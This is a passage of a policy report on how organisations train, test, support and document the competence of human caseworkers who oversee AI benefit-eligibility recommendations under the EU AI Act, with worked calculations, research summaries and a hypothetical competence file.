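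A caseworker who catches 90% of wrong recommendations, which is a very good result, still misses about 13 a year. If every successful appeal led to a retest, the office would repeatedly test good caseworkers and teach them to fear appeals. A single miss is weak evidence about the caseworker's ability, but it may reveal a kind of error that nobody in the office knows, so it is more useful to turn the case into a practice file and see how many colleagues also miss it. A caseworker needs a retest when the error was serious and plain from the file, or when they keep making the same kind of error.

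The trigger for a very low number of objections is based on how many errors a competent caseworker should catch. If 3% of recommendations are wrong, 400 files contain about 12 errors, and someone who catches 80% of them will object about ten times, even if she never questions a correct recommendation. The chance that she objects twice or less is about 0.4%, so a count that low very likely has a cause other than luck.

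She may lack skill, but it's also possible that the provider has improved the system or that the team leader has given her the simplest files. If only one recommendation in 500 were wrong, it would be normal for her to raise no objections in 400 files. The office therefore needs a current estimate of the error rate, for example from files that a second caseworker decides independently, and should adjust the trigger when the rate changes. If she passes the test but still confirms everything at her desk, more training is unlikely to help, and the office should look at her working conditions.

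The office should never turn this trigger into a target. If caseworkers know they must object three times a month, they will object to three files even without good reason, and those applicants will wait longer for their money.

Someone who fails a test stops deciding alone until she passes. The office could borrow the screeners' limit of about three months and give her other work if she still hasn't passed by then. Without a limit, supervision by a colleague can quietly become permanent, and the colleague has less and less time for their own files.

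### How this compares with a yearly review

Velasco and colleagues propose a simpler rule for their oversight tier, under which the organisation reviews each overseer's documented assessment at least once a year or when the system changes. Elsewhere in their brief, they call for a review when a person's role changes, which would cover many new types of case.

The two rules agree on the yearly interval and on updates. The proposal does not mention absences, incidents or a lack of objections, although a yearly review might pick them up months later. It also does not define "review", so an office could comply by having a manager reread and re-sign last year's assessment, which would not reveal faded skill or a new kind of error. If "review" means a new test on current files, most of the difference between the two rules disappears.

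The proposal's simplicity is an advantage. A small employer can remember one date a year and one trigger, and will probably apply them more reliably than a list of seven occasions. For an agency with a single overseer, a sensible minimum would be a yearly test with files from the provider, a short test after each significant update, and another after a long absence. The remaining triggers need statistics that a small agency may not have. If its overseer took a year instead of a month to handle 400 files, her yearly test would come before there were enough files for the count of objections to reveal a problem.

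## Authority, time and support that overseers need besides training

A caseworker who passes every practical test can still send out a wrong refusal if her team leader reverses her objections or she has two minutes for a file that needs ten. Article 26(2) of the AI Act lists authority and support alongside competence and training, but doesn't define authority or support. In a benefits office, authority means that the caseworker can change an outcome without needing permission each time or being penalised. Support means whatever else she needs from the office to use that authority well, such as time, information and someone to ask.

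### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | Meaning | The caseworker lacks it when |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The team leader routinely reinstates refusals that she has rejected |
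| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation and her options | The screen shows total wages but not the employer who paid them |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out | She is too tired to take in the letter she is reading |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Her bonus depends on how many files she closes |

Sterz and colleagues find that Article 26(2) covers causal power and epistemic access, but they find little in the Act about intentions. The word "support" arguably covers self-control too, since an exhausted caseworker cannot use her right to object. The problem in the warehouse worker's file was the input. Sterz and colleagues also note that Article 14(4) requires overseers to understand the system's output but does not mention its input.

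Training can help with all four conditions, but it cannot add a missing button, shorten a queue or change what the office rewards. Sterz and colleagues give a conceptual account and leave open how much of each condition a particular job requires. An office can still use the account to work out why a trained caseworker performs badly.

### Authority to change the decision

An overseer can have formal authority but little power in practice. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a choice that makes no real difference, such as pressing a stop button that does not work. The caseworker's option to reject a recommendation would also be a pseudo-option if the eligibility software restored the original recommendation overnight.

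Overseers may also object less often when objecting takes more work than agreeing, for example when they can confirm a recommendation with one click but must write a report and get a signature to reject it. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who expect to have to justify an override may let an output stand even when they doubt it. The organization still needs overseers' reasons to learn from their objections. It could keep the form short and also ask for reasons in a random sample of confirmations, so that agreeing is not always easier.

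EU data protection law required this kind of authority before the AI Act did. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. A benefits office can take such decisions only in limited cases, for example when a law authorises them and includes safeguards. The EU's data protection authorities explain in 2018 guidelines, endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, that a token human check does not avoid this restriction. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant information.

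According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), these guidelines and UK guidance from 2020 also warn that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. However, an agreement rate is hard to interpret by itself and is less informative than a reviewer's detection rate. If 97% of the eligibility system's recommendations are correct, a caseworker who never made a mistake would still agree with it 97% of the time.

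The Court of Justice of the EU made the restriction harder to avoid in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reads the judgment as meaning that a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on an automated result, even when a person had real power to decide differently. They conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be taking automated decisions under Article 22. In their view, the organisation using the system is normally responsible under the GDPR, so the office could not pass this problem on to its software provider.

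### What workload does to a review

The caseworker reviews about 20 recommendations a day at four minutes each, and spends the rest of her time on applicants, documents and letters. Suppose a backlog builds up and the office assigns her to review recommendations all day, with a target of 120 files in seven hours:

420 minutes ÷ 120 files = 3.5 minutes per file

At her usual pace, 120 files would take eight hours, and objections take extra time because she has to write down her reasons and request documents. If 3% of recommendations are wrong, and she objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones, she objects to about 12% of files, or 14 to 15 a day. If each objection adds ten minutes, they add almost two and a half hours to her day.

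| Files per day | Minutes per file | Minutes left for reading each file |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 80 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 60 | 7.0 | 5.8 |

At 120 files a day, each objection takes the time she would need to read four other files. The easiest way for her to meet the target is to object less, even if no one tells her to. If the office tested her at four minutes per file, the result is weak evidence of how well she works at 2.3 minutes. On these assumptions, a target of about 80 files a day would best match the test conditions, and allowing for breaks would lower it further.

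The calculation does not show how many more errors she would miss, because that depends on the files. Sterz and colleagues expect time pressure to reduce what overseers know about a case and, in extreme situations, their ability to intervene. If hurrying lowered her detection rate by 20 percentage points, it would cancel the gain from a course that had raised the rate from 50% to 70%.

A light workload can cause problems too. Sterz and colleagues describe oversight so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, and badly designed jobs in which people override outputs just to feel needed. They recommend varied, visibly important work with some autonomy and feedback. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that satisfying work may make overseers more likely to have intentions that suit the role, although designers cannot prevent someone with bad intentions from overseeing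 badly. A day that combines reviews and contact with applicants, like the caseworker's normal day, is probably better than seven hours of either.

### When overseers put their employer first

An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, illustrates the condition of fitting intentions. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a measure of work performance, and decided how much borrowed money to return, as a measure of creditworthiness. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system. A "generic" system used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, while a "fair" system used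 neither characteristic.

The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking and randomly assigned them to use the generic system (477 people), the fair system (474) or no AI (460). Each participant chose between two applicants twelve times and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well. The researchers told participants how their system treated gender and nationality, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

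Participants followed the generic system as often as the fair one, so the warning did not make them more cautious. They followed neither closely: even when the system rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. But over thousands of choices, this small, consistent influence was enough to change the overall result. Participants without AI favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system participants discriminated against women and against Italians.

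Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low rate of agreement as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. In the Commission's summaries, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) stresses that they followed fair and unfair systems alike and that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. An office that watched only for excessive agreement would have missed the problem, because these overseers disagreed with the system very often.

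Follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants helped to explain these choices. The participants saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted more guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

The experiment is less informative about how often real overseers discriminate, because participants chose between applicants with only a few listed characteristics and were paid for performance, not fairness. Most would also have earned more by following either system than they did through their own choices. But real employers also reward performance, so the conflict of interest is realistic. A course on discrimination would probably not resolve it if managers judged caseworkers only by speed and cost. The head of the office has to state in writing that correcting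 a wrong refusal takes priority over the daily target, and accept that work will be slower on some days as a result.

### Whether oversight makes flawed systems look safe

Even good working conditions would not answer Green's objection to human oversight as a policy. He surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms from around the world, including 23 passed or proposed laws. Some restricted decisions made without any human involvement, some protected the discretion of officials, and others demanded "meaningful" human involvement. His argument has four steps:

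1. These policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably correct an algorithm's errors and biases.
3. The condition therefore provides little protection but reassures the public, so agencies can adopt systems they should have improved or rejected.
4. When a system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who oversaw it.

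Green supports the second step with cases from public authorities as well as experiments. Police in London used live facial recognition, which compares people passing a camera with a list of wanted people. A study by Fussey and Murray, which Green cites, found that officers judged the system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate, although they were under no obligation to follow the system. Judges in several parts of the United States, by contrast, often override a risk score that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and some research finds that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Few officials have more authority than a judge, so authority does not guarantee good oversight either.

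Green concludes that if an agency trusts a system only because it expects staff to override it often, it should improve the system or stop using it. He also criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *State v. Loomis*, which allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing provided that the score did not determine the sentence. The court noted that the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green argues that a score is useful only if it is allowed to change decisions, in which case it has to be good enough to do so.

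Sterz and colleagues agree that oversight often fails, but they regard the evidence as mixed and warn against dismissing oversight before defining what makes it effective. They point to cases in which people caught errors. Green also cites one, a child welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* gives examples of both success and failure, and calls for testing oversight instead of assuming either outcome. Practice helped people in the spacecraft experiment, which supports this position. The second step of Green's argument is therefore too strong if it means that people can never oversee well, but it is a good reason not to assume that they will.

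Green also argues that people can hardly check a system that is more accurate than they are. This argument is convincing when both have the same information. But the caseworker can read the letter about the disabled brother, which the system never processed, so she can correct that underpayment even if the system calculates most benefits more accurately than she does.

The AI Act partly addresses the third step. A high-risk system remains high-risk when it has a human reviewer, so its provider must still meet requirements on accuracy, data and risk management. Laux and Ruschemeier identify a gap in Article 6(3), which exempts some systems that do not pose a significant risk. One of its conditions covers systems that are not meant to influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". The provider judges for itself whether the exemption applies, and may underestimate how readily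 reviewers will defer to the system. Green's concern is justified here, because promising human review can help a provider avoid the stricter duties.

Green wants agencies to justify a system in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to submit that justification for public review and approval. He does not propose letting algorithms decide alone. A benefits office could provide much of the required evidence by testing caseworkers on the new system before it goes live. If they catch only a third of the serious errors, the office has a reason to delay the launch. Green would still object to some systems whose overseers passed the test because, in his view, good oversight cannot justify even an accurate system if it violates people's rights.

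### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains the fourth step of Green's argument. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system. An Observer column on the blog Memex applies the idea to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Air France pilots and the safety driver of an Uber car.

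Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. According to Green, all three companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation. The police chief called the investigation "sloppy" and said that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

At that error rate, even an excellent overseer would accept mostly wrong matches. Of 100 matches, 96 would be wrong. An overseer who caught 90% of those and accepted all 4 right ones would still accept about 10 wrong matches, so roughly seven in ten accepted matches would be wrong. More training for the detective could not have made this system safe to use as grounds for arrest.

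Overseers can still be to blame. Green accepts that the Detroit officers could have investigated more thoroughly. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and that several people can share responsibility for the same harm. A caseworker who had ten minutes, a clear payslip and full authority but confirmed the refusal without reading it is partly responsible for the outcome. If she had two minutes and the screen hid the employer's name, more of the responsibility lies with the people who set the target and approved the screen.

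Overseers seem to judge their own role similarly. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than participants who had one. Authority and support therefore protect the caseworker as well as the applicant. After a serious error, the office should check how many files she had that day and what her screen showed before deciding whether to discipline her.

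### Who must prevent automation bias

The Act names automation bias only in Article 14, which covers how providers design the system. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division of duties does not match the causes of the bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, working environment, training and the choice of overseers. They suggest reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that each organisation must deal with the causes it controls. On this reading, a benefits office could not blame its software provider for over-reliance caused by a target of 120 files a day.

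This reading is plausible but not certain, since Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Its practical advantage is that it places the duty on whoever can change the conditions. If the provider alone were responsible, it might consider a warning in the manual sufficient. It might also design the system to encourage too many objections, because the office and its applicants would have to deal with the consequences.

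A duty to keep people aware of a bias is also hard to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind and a single wrong decision is rarely proof of bias. A caseworker who confirms a wrong refusal may have deferred to the system, misread a payslip or misunderstood the law. Researchers normally detect automation bias by comparing many decisions in an experiment, and recreating the original conditions after a complaint would be slow and expensive. In disputes about fairness, the parties may not agree on what the right decision was.

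Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight. An expert could examine what the provider told overseers about automation bias and the times recorded for each decision. If a caseworker had confirmed 60 refusals in 40 minutes, the expert would have reason to doubt that she had read them, even without knowing her state of mind.

Practical tests avoid some of these difficulties, because they produce many decisions on files with known answers. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing an oversight arrangement for automation bias could become the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would prescribe such a costly test for every high-risk system. They propose instead that technical standards refer to the current state of research, possibly with a checklist that psychologists have verified. This would help keep the standards up to date,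 though a checklist would not measure anyone's skill.

### How to read failed tests

Test results can help an office decide whether to retrain a caseworker or change the conditions she works under. If she fails and her colleagues pass under the same conditions, the office should retrain her. If most of them fail, it should first look for a shared cause in the interface, the workload or the system.

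Chance alone will produce some failures. Suppose ten caseworkers each catch 90% of errors and take the test with 40 seeded errors and a pass mark of 33. The chance that at least one fails is about one in three, but the chance that three or more fail is less than 1%, so three failures suggest a cause other than bad luck. If all three are new employees, they may simply need more training. If they are experienced and missed the same files, a shared cause is more likely.

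The office can look for that cause by giving the group new files of the same kind and changing one condition at a time.

| Result with the new files | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| They find the errors when they have more time | Workload | Fewer files per day, or more staff |
| They find them when the evidence appears beside the recommendation | Interface | The screen, at the provider's or the office's expense |
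| They find them when they decide before seeing the recommendation | Deference to the system | Show the recommendation later, and add practice on its errors |
| They miss them in every condition, but experts find them | Missing knowledge | The content of the course |
| Experts cannot find them from the file either | Missing evidence | The system or its data, or stop using it for such files |

The fourth row is an exception to the rule because most of a group can fail when the course left something out, and repeating the same course would not help. The office should also check the reference answers, since everyone can fail if the test is faulty.

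Before the office corrects a shared cause, the caseworkers who failed are still not safe to work alone. Until then, a second person could check the affected files, or staff could decide them without the system. If the office retrains everyone instead and the next test under the same conditions produces the same failures, it will have lost time while applicants kept receiving wrong decisions. Retraining may still be tempting because the office can book a course within a week, while a new screen may take a year and a lower target costs money every day.

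An agency with a single overseer has no colleagues to compare her with, but it can vary the conditions of her test or ask the provider how other customers' overseers perform on the same files. If most overseers miss the same error, the provider has good reason to change the system for all its customers.

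## How competence is documented and whether it should be certified

A benefits office that has tested its caseworkers and corrected their working conditions may still have to prove their competence to an outsider, such as an inspector, a court, or another office that wants to hire one of them. An attendance list for the one-hour course is the easiest record to keep, but it is weak evidence of competence.

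### What each record proves

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance or completion | The caseworker took the course | Whether she learned anything |
| Quiz score | She knew certain facts that day | Whether she can use them on a file |
| Self-rating | How capable she thinks she is | Whether she is right |
| Practical test result | The share of known errors she caught and of correct recommendations she rejected | Whether she does as well on an ordinary day |
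| Results from real work | How she handles files at her usual pace | Errors that nobody has discovered, and errors too rare to have come up |

A calculation shows how much more an employer can learn from a test result than from a record of course completion. Suppose a region has 100 caseworkers who have all completed the course. Sixty of them catch 90% of wrong recommendations, and the other 40 catch 70%. An employer wants to hire someone from the stronger group but can see only one of the two kinds of record.

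| Record | Stronger caseworkers who have it | Weaker caseworkers who have it | Chance that a holder is from the stronger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the course | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Caught at least 8 of 10 seeded errors | About 56 | About 15 | 79% |
| Caught at least 33 of 40 seeded errors | About 58 | About 2 | 96% |

The completion record is useless to this employer because everyone has one. A quiz score might help, but only if people who score well also catch more errors. An office could check this by comparing each caseworker's quiz score with the number of errors they catch in a test.

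### Questionnaires on AI literacy

Researchers have mostly measured AI literacy by asking people to rate themselves. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 22 studies that validated 16 scales. Thirteen use self-ratings, and the other three use questions with right and wrong answers.

On one common self-rating scale, people rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 7. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* quotes one of them: "I always comply with ethical principles when using AI applications or products". Researchers also use the scale with professionals, for example in *Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Readiness Among Clinical Nurses*. A caseworker who rated herself as highly as possible would score the maximum of 84 without reviewing a case, and her confidence would be weak evidence of skill. Lintner cites research in which people could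 not recognise deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI, but were highly confident that they could.

The three scales with right answers test knowledge of AI in general. One has 20 multiple-choice questions for middle-school pupils. Another has 56 true-or-false statements for the general public, but Lintner sees signs that too many people get top marks, which makes it hard to tell good test-takers from very good ones. The third, the most suitable for a workplace, has 30 multiple-choice questions and a sorting task. Its developers wrote it for university students, though Lintner thinks it would arguably suit professionals who encounter AI at work. A caseworker could correctly answer every question, such as how supervised learning differs from unsupervised learning, and still fail to notice that a file contains another woman's wages.

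No study had tested any of the 16 scales for measurement error, which is how much a score varies when the person hasn't changed. If a caseworker scores 20 before a course and 23 afterwards, nobody can tell whether she learned something or her score varied by chance. No one had tested whether translated versions work like the originals either, so German and Spanish scores may not be comparable. That would be a serious problem for a certificate meant to be valid across the EU.

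Lintner did the review alone. The search ran only up to June 2024, so better instruments may have appeared since. *The Six-Facet Artificial Intelligence Literacy Questionnaire (SFAILQ)*, which presents a newer instrument, criticises an earlier scale for leaving out ethics. A questionnaire that covers more topics measures AI literacy more fully, but it does not show whether someone can oversee a system. The questions that Gosciak and colleagues wrote for caseworkers are much closer to the job.

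### Whether internal records are enough

Article 4 of the AI Act does not require a certificate, and organisations can instead keep an internal record of training and other guidance, according to *Article 4*, a copy of the Commission's answers on the site of AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, takes the same view of the amended wording on its page *AI Literacy*.

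The Bundesnetzagentur recommends that organisations record the type, content and length of the training they give, and who took part. It warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if someone suffers harm, and says that good records help an organisation defend itself.

Internal records can also be enough for Article 26(2), which requires neither a certificate nor an outside examiner. But they need to contain different information, because Article 26(2) is about the competence of the person assigned to oversee a particular system, while the recommended details mostly describe a course. The Bundesnetzagentur also suggests evaluating whether training has met its objectives, which would produce useful evidence if the office's objective were, for example, that caseworkers catch at least 80% of wrong recommendations.

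An authority that reads Article 26(2) leniently might accept a list of completed courses. An office that relies on this is taking a risk, particularly if an inspection follows a wrongful refusal. The Bundesnetzagentur says that Article 4 does not require regular advance checks by authorities, so an office may not have to produce its records until something has gone wrong. A test held after a complaint can't show that the caseworker was competent when the office assigned her to oversight.

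### What technical standards add

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. According to *Information technology* (2026), a page by Slovenia's standards institute, SIST, it applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI. Like ISO's other management standards, it requires an organisation to determine what competence its people need and ensure they have it through education, training or experience. The organisation must also evaluate any steps it takes to fill gaps and keep documents as evidence. Velasco and colleagues regard the standard as a model for recording competence.

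The standard is a good model for keeping records, but the words "education, training or experience" allow an office to rely on a diploma or years of service. Certification under the standard covers the organisation's management system, not any individual's skill, so a benefits office could be certified and still employ a caseworker who misses most wrong refusals.

Standards on human oversight were still in development in April 2025, when Langer and colleagues wrote about compliance testing. The table shows how far the relevant documents had progressed by late 2026.

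| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI in an organisation | Published in 2023, and as a European standard in Slovenia in May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance for human oversight | Draft of November 2025, with comments until 16 February 2026 |
| EN 18229-3 | Requirements and guidance for human oversight | Draft of August 2026, with comments until 7 October 2026 |
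| EN 18274 | Competence of professional AI ethicists | Final draft of April 2026 |

EN 18229-3 is the standard most closely connected to the AI Act. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project page by Germany's standards institute DIN, still lists it as a draft. According to the Serbian institute ISS, human oversight was originally part of EN 18229-1, so older guides may use that number. The draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so a benefits office that uses another company's system is not its main audience.

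Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that conform to it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, as SIST's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains for a related standard on quality management. This would help the provider of the eligibility system more than the office, because a well-designed system does not prove that the caseworker can use it.

Small organisations also have to pay to read these documents. DIN charges from €105.20 for the draft of EN 18229-3 and, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025), from €74.40 for the draft of ISO/IEC 42105.

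### The dispute over certificates

Velasco and colleagues oppose introducing AI literacy certificates for now. They point out that the Commission does not accept completing any course as evidence of compliance, so companies can profit from courses that look compliant without testing whether anyone learns from them. A certificate would only make these untested courses look rigorous. They want governments to work with industry, training providers and researchers to commission a validated way to measure learning first.

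Employers get little help from the market in judging which AI literacy courses work. *AI Literacy Programs in Europe*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists courses and invites providers to submit more, but does not claim that any of them satisfies the law.

Britain has an early example of a certificate. According to Velasco and colleagues, people who complete short courses on a government website receive a government-backed digital badge that they can show to any employer. The industry develops the courses, which are assessed against a national benchmark for AI skills, so an employer can expect them to cover suitable topics. But if people earn the badge by completing a course, it is much weaker evidence of what they can do.

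The best argument for certification is that it could protect people who cannot protect themselves. The warehouse worker can't choose her caseworker or ask to see the caseworker's test results. Her benefits office marks its own staff's tests, without the independence that EU rules require of institutes that certify airport screeners. In *AI literacy is not a luxury*, Goodger calls for binding and effective mandates to build AI literacy. An outside examination would be one way to make a mandate effective.

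A certificate could also save time when people change jobs. If a caseworker moves to another office with the same eligibility system, her new employer could accept a recent result instead of testing her again. Velasco and colleagues also want workers to have their skills recognised when they change employers, and buyers to have a minimum standard for courses. They believe a common framework could achieve both without certificates.

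Velasco and colleagues' objection to certificates is strongest for AI literacy in general, because nobody has agreed on what an AI-literate person must be able to do. It is weaker for an eligibility system, where an office can count how many wrong recommendations a caseworker catches. They also want every overseer's competence assessed and documented, although no validated instrument exists for that either. These positions may be consistent, because an office can quickly correct a poor internal test, while other employers and courts may rely on a certificate for years.

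A general certificate in AI oversight would overstate what its holder can do, since someone who is good at spotting mismatched wages may be poor at comparing faces. Aviation has a better arrangement, in which airline pilots need both a licence and a type rating, a qualification for the type of aircraft they fly. A certificate for overseers could similarly name the system, its version, the kinds of error tested, the result and the date. It would be much less useful after a major update, and fully useful only to employers with the same system.

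DIN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026) shows that standards bodies already write competence requirements for particular occupations. A similar standard for overseers could specify how to build and mark a test while leaving the practice files to people who know the system. Until then, a detailed test report that a caseworker can show to her next employer would provide much of the benefit of a certificate. Without an independent examiner, though, applicants would still depend on the office's honesty or on an inspector.

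### What testing costs a small organisation

Building a test costs the same number of hours whether two people take it or two hundred. If building it takes *F* hours, each overseer spends *v* hours on it and there are *n* overseers, the cost in hours per overseer is:

*F* ÷ *n* + *v*

Suppose that building the test takes 30 hours and each overseer spends 6.

| Overseers | Building time per overseer | Total per overseer |
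|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 hours | 36 hours |
| 2 | 15 hours | 21 hours |
| 10 | 3 hours | 9 hours |
| 50 | 0.6 hours | 6.6 hours |
| 200 | 0.15 hours | About 6 hours |

A recruitment agency with two overseers would spend 42 hours in total, slightly more than one person's working week. This is manageable if the agency does it once, but harder to justify if it has to rebuild the test after every update.

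Thirty hours may also be too optimistic an estimate for building the test. At four minutes per file, six hours is enough for 90 files, far fewer than the 160 in the other test. If three experienced colleagues check every file at the same pace, they need 18 hours in total. That leaves 12 hours to write the 90 files, or eight minutes each, which is realistic only if someone can adapt existing cases. If building the test took 120 hours instead, the time per person would rise from 21 to 66 hours for two overseers, but only from about 6 to 6.6 hours for two hundred.

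The European Parliament and Council of the EU were concerned about the burden on smaller enterprises when they amended Article 4. Testing adds to that burden, but organisations can share most of the work. If 50 agencies with two overseers each use the same system and build their own tests, they spend 1,500 hours just building them. Building one shared test takes 30 hours. Even if each agency then spends three hours adding its own files, the total is about 7.8 hours per overseer instead of 21.

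The provider is well placed to build a shared test because it knows how its system fails and can spread the cost across all its customers. But a test full of difficult errors would draw attention to the product's faults, so the provider may prefer errors that are easy to spot. Customers can reduce this problem by adding files from their own complaints and appeals and agreeing in the purchase contract which known faults the test must cover.

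A trade body has less reason to hide a product's faults, and it can collect errors from many members. However, its members may use a dozen systems, each of which needs its own files. Members also pay the trade body's fees and might press for an easy test.

Benefits offices often apply the same national law, so a ministry or national benefits agency could write one test for all offices that use the same system. It could also mark the tests, which would give applicants some of the independent assessment that a certificate is meant to provide. Private employers are more likely to get public help from existing programmes. The Commission's *AI Literacy* refers small firms to the European Digital Innovation Hubs, 251 centres that help smaller companies and public bodies digitalise their work.

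Much of the free support is better suited to teaching general knowledge. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) advertises free introductory courses by a German learning platform, and the Commission's collection contains more than 40 literacy practices, according to data.europa.eu. Introductory courses are plentiful because any organisation can use them. Practice files for one eligibility system have few potential users, and a small deployer can hardly afford to write them alone. Public money would probably do more good if spent on these files, but they could not go into an open collection because caseworkers would be able to look up the answers.

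### A file for one caseworker

In May 2028, an inspector visits the benefits office after an applicant complains about a wrongful refusal and asks how the office knows the caseworker was competent. The office could answer with the following hypothetical file.

| Document | Contents |
|---|---|
| Assignment, 2 December 2027 | Reviews recommendations on unemployment benefit. May change or reject any of them without permission. Reports repeated errors to the team leader. |
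| Required standard, 4 October 2027 | Catch at least 33 of 40 errors, including at least 12 of the 16 wrong refusals based on another person's wages. Object to no more than 15% of correct recommendations. |
| Training, October 2027 | The one-hour general course, a lesson on how the system matches wage records, and practice files with feedback. |
| Practical test, November 2027 | Caught 35 of 40 errors: 15 of 16 involving wages, 8 of 12 underpayments that depended on a letter, all 8 wrong dates and all 4 unfamiliar errors. Objected to 11 of 120 correct recommendations (9%). |
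| Follow-up, November 2027 | Extra practice on attached letters. Caught 10 of 12 errors in new files of this kind. |
| System update, March 2028 | Short test on the new method of matching wages. Caught 7 of 8 errors. |
| Ordinary work, January to April 2028 | Caught 12 of 15 seeded errors. Objected to 110 of about 1,600 recommendations. The team leader reversed 3 of these objections and gave reasons. |
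| Working conditions | About 20 files a day, with four minutes for each and more time when she objects. |

The dates let the inspector check that the office set the standard before the test and tested the caseworker before assigning her. The office should also record how uncertain the main result is. If she caught 35 of 40 errors, the 95% confidence interval for her true detection rate is about 74% to 95%, so the result does not prove that she catches at least 80% of errors.

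The four missed letters should stay in the file. If the complaint concerns a fact in an attachment, the inspector can see that the office knew about this weakness and how it responded. If the complaint concerns wages, the inspector may want to look at that day's workload and the information on the screen, because the caseworker had shown that she could find wage errors.

The office should keep the test questions and answers separate from the overseer's file, since her colleagues will take similar tests. Only people who need the file should have access to it. If she returns from a long absence, the file needs only the dates and the result of her return test, not the reason she was away. A recruitment agency with one overseer could fit the same information on one page.
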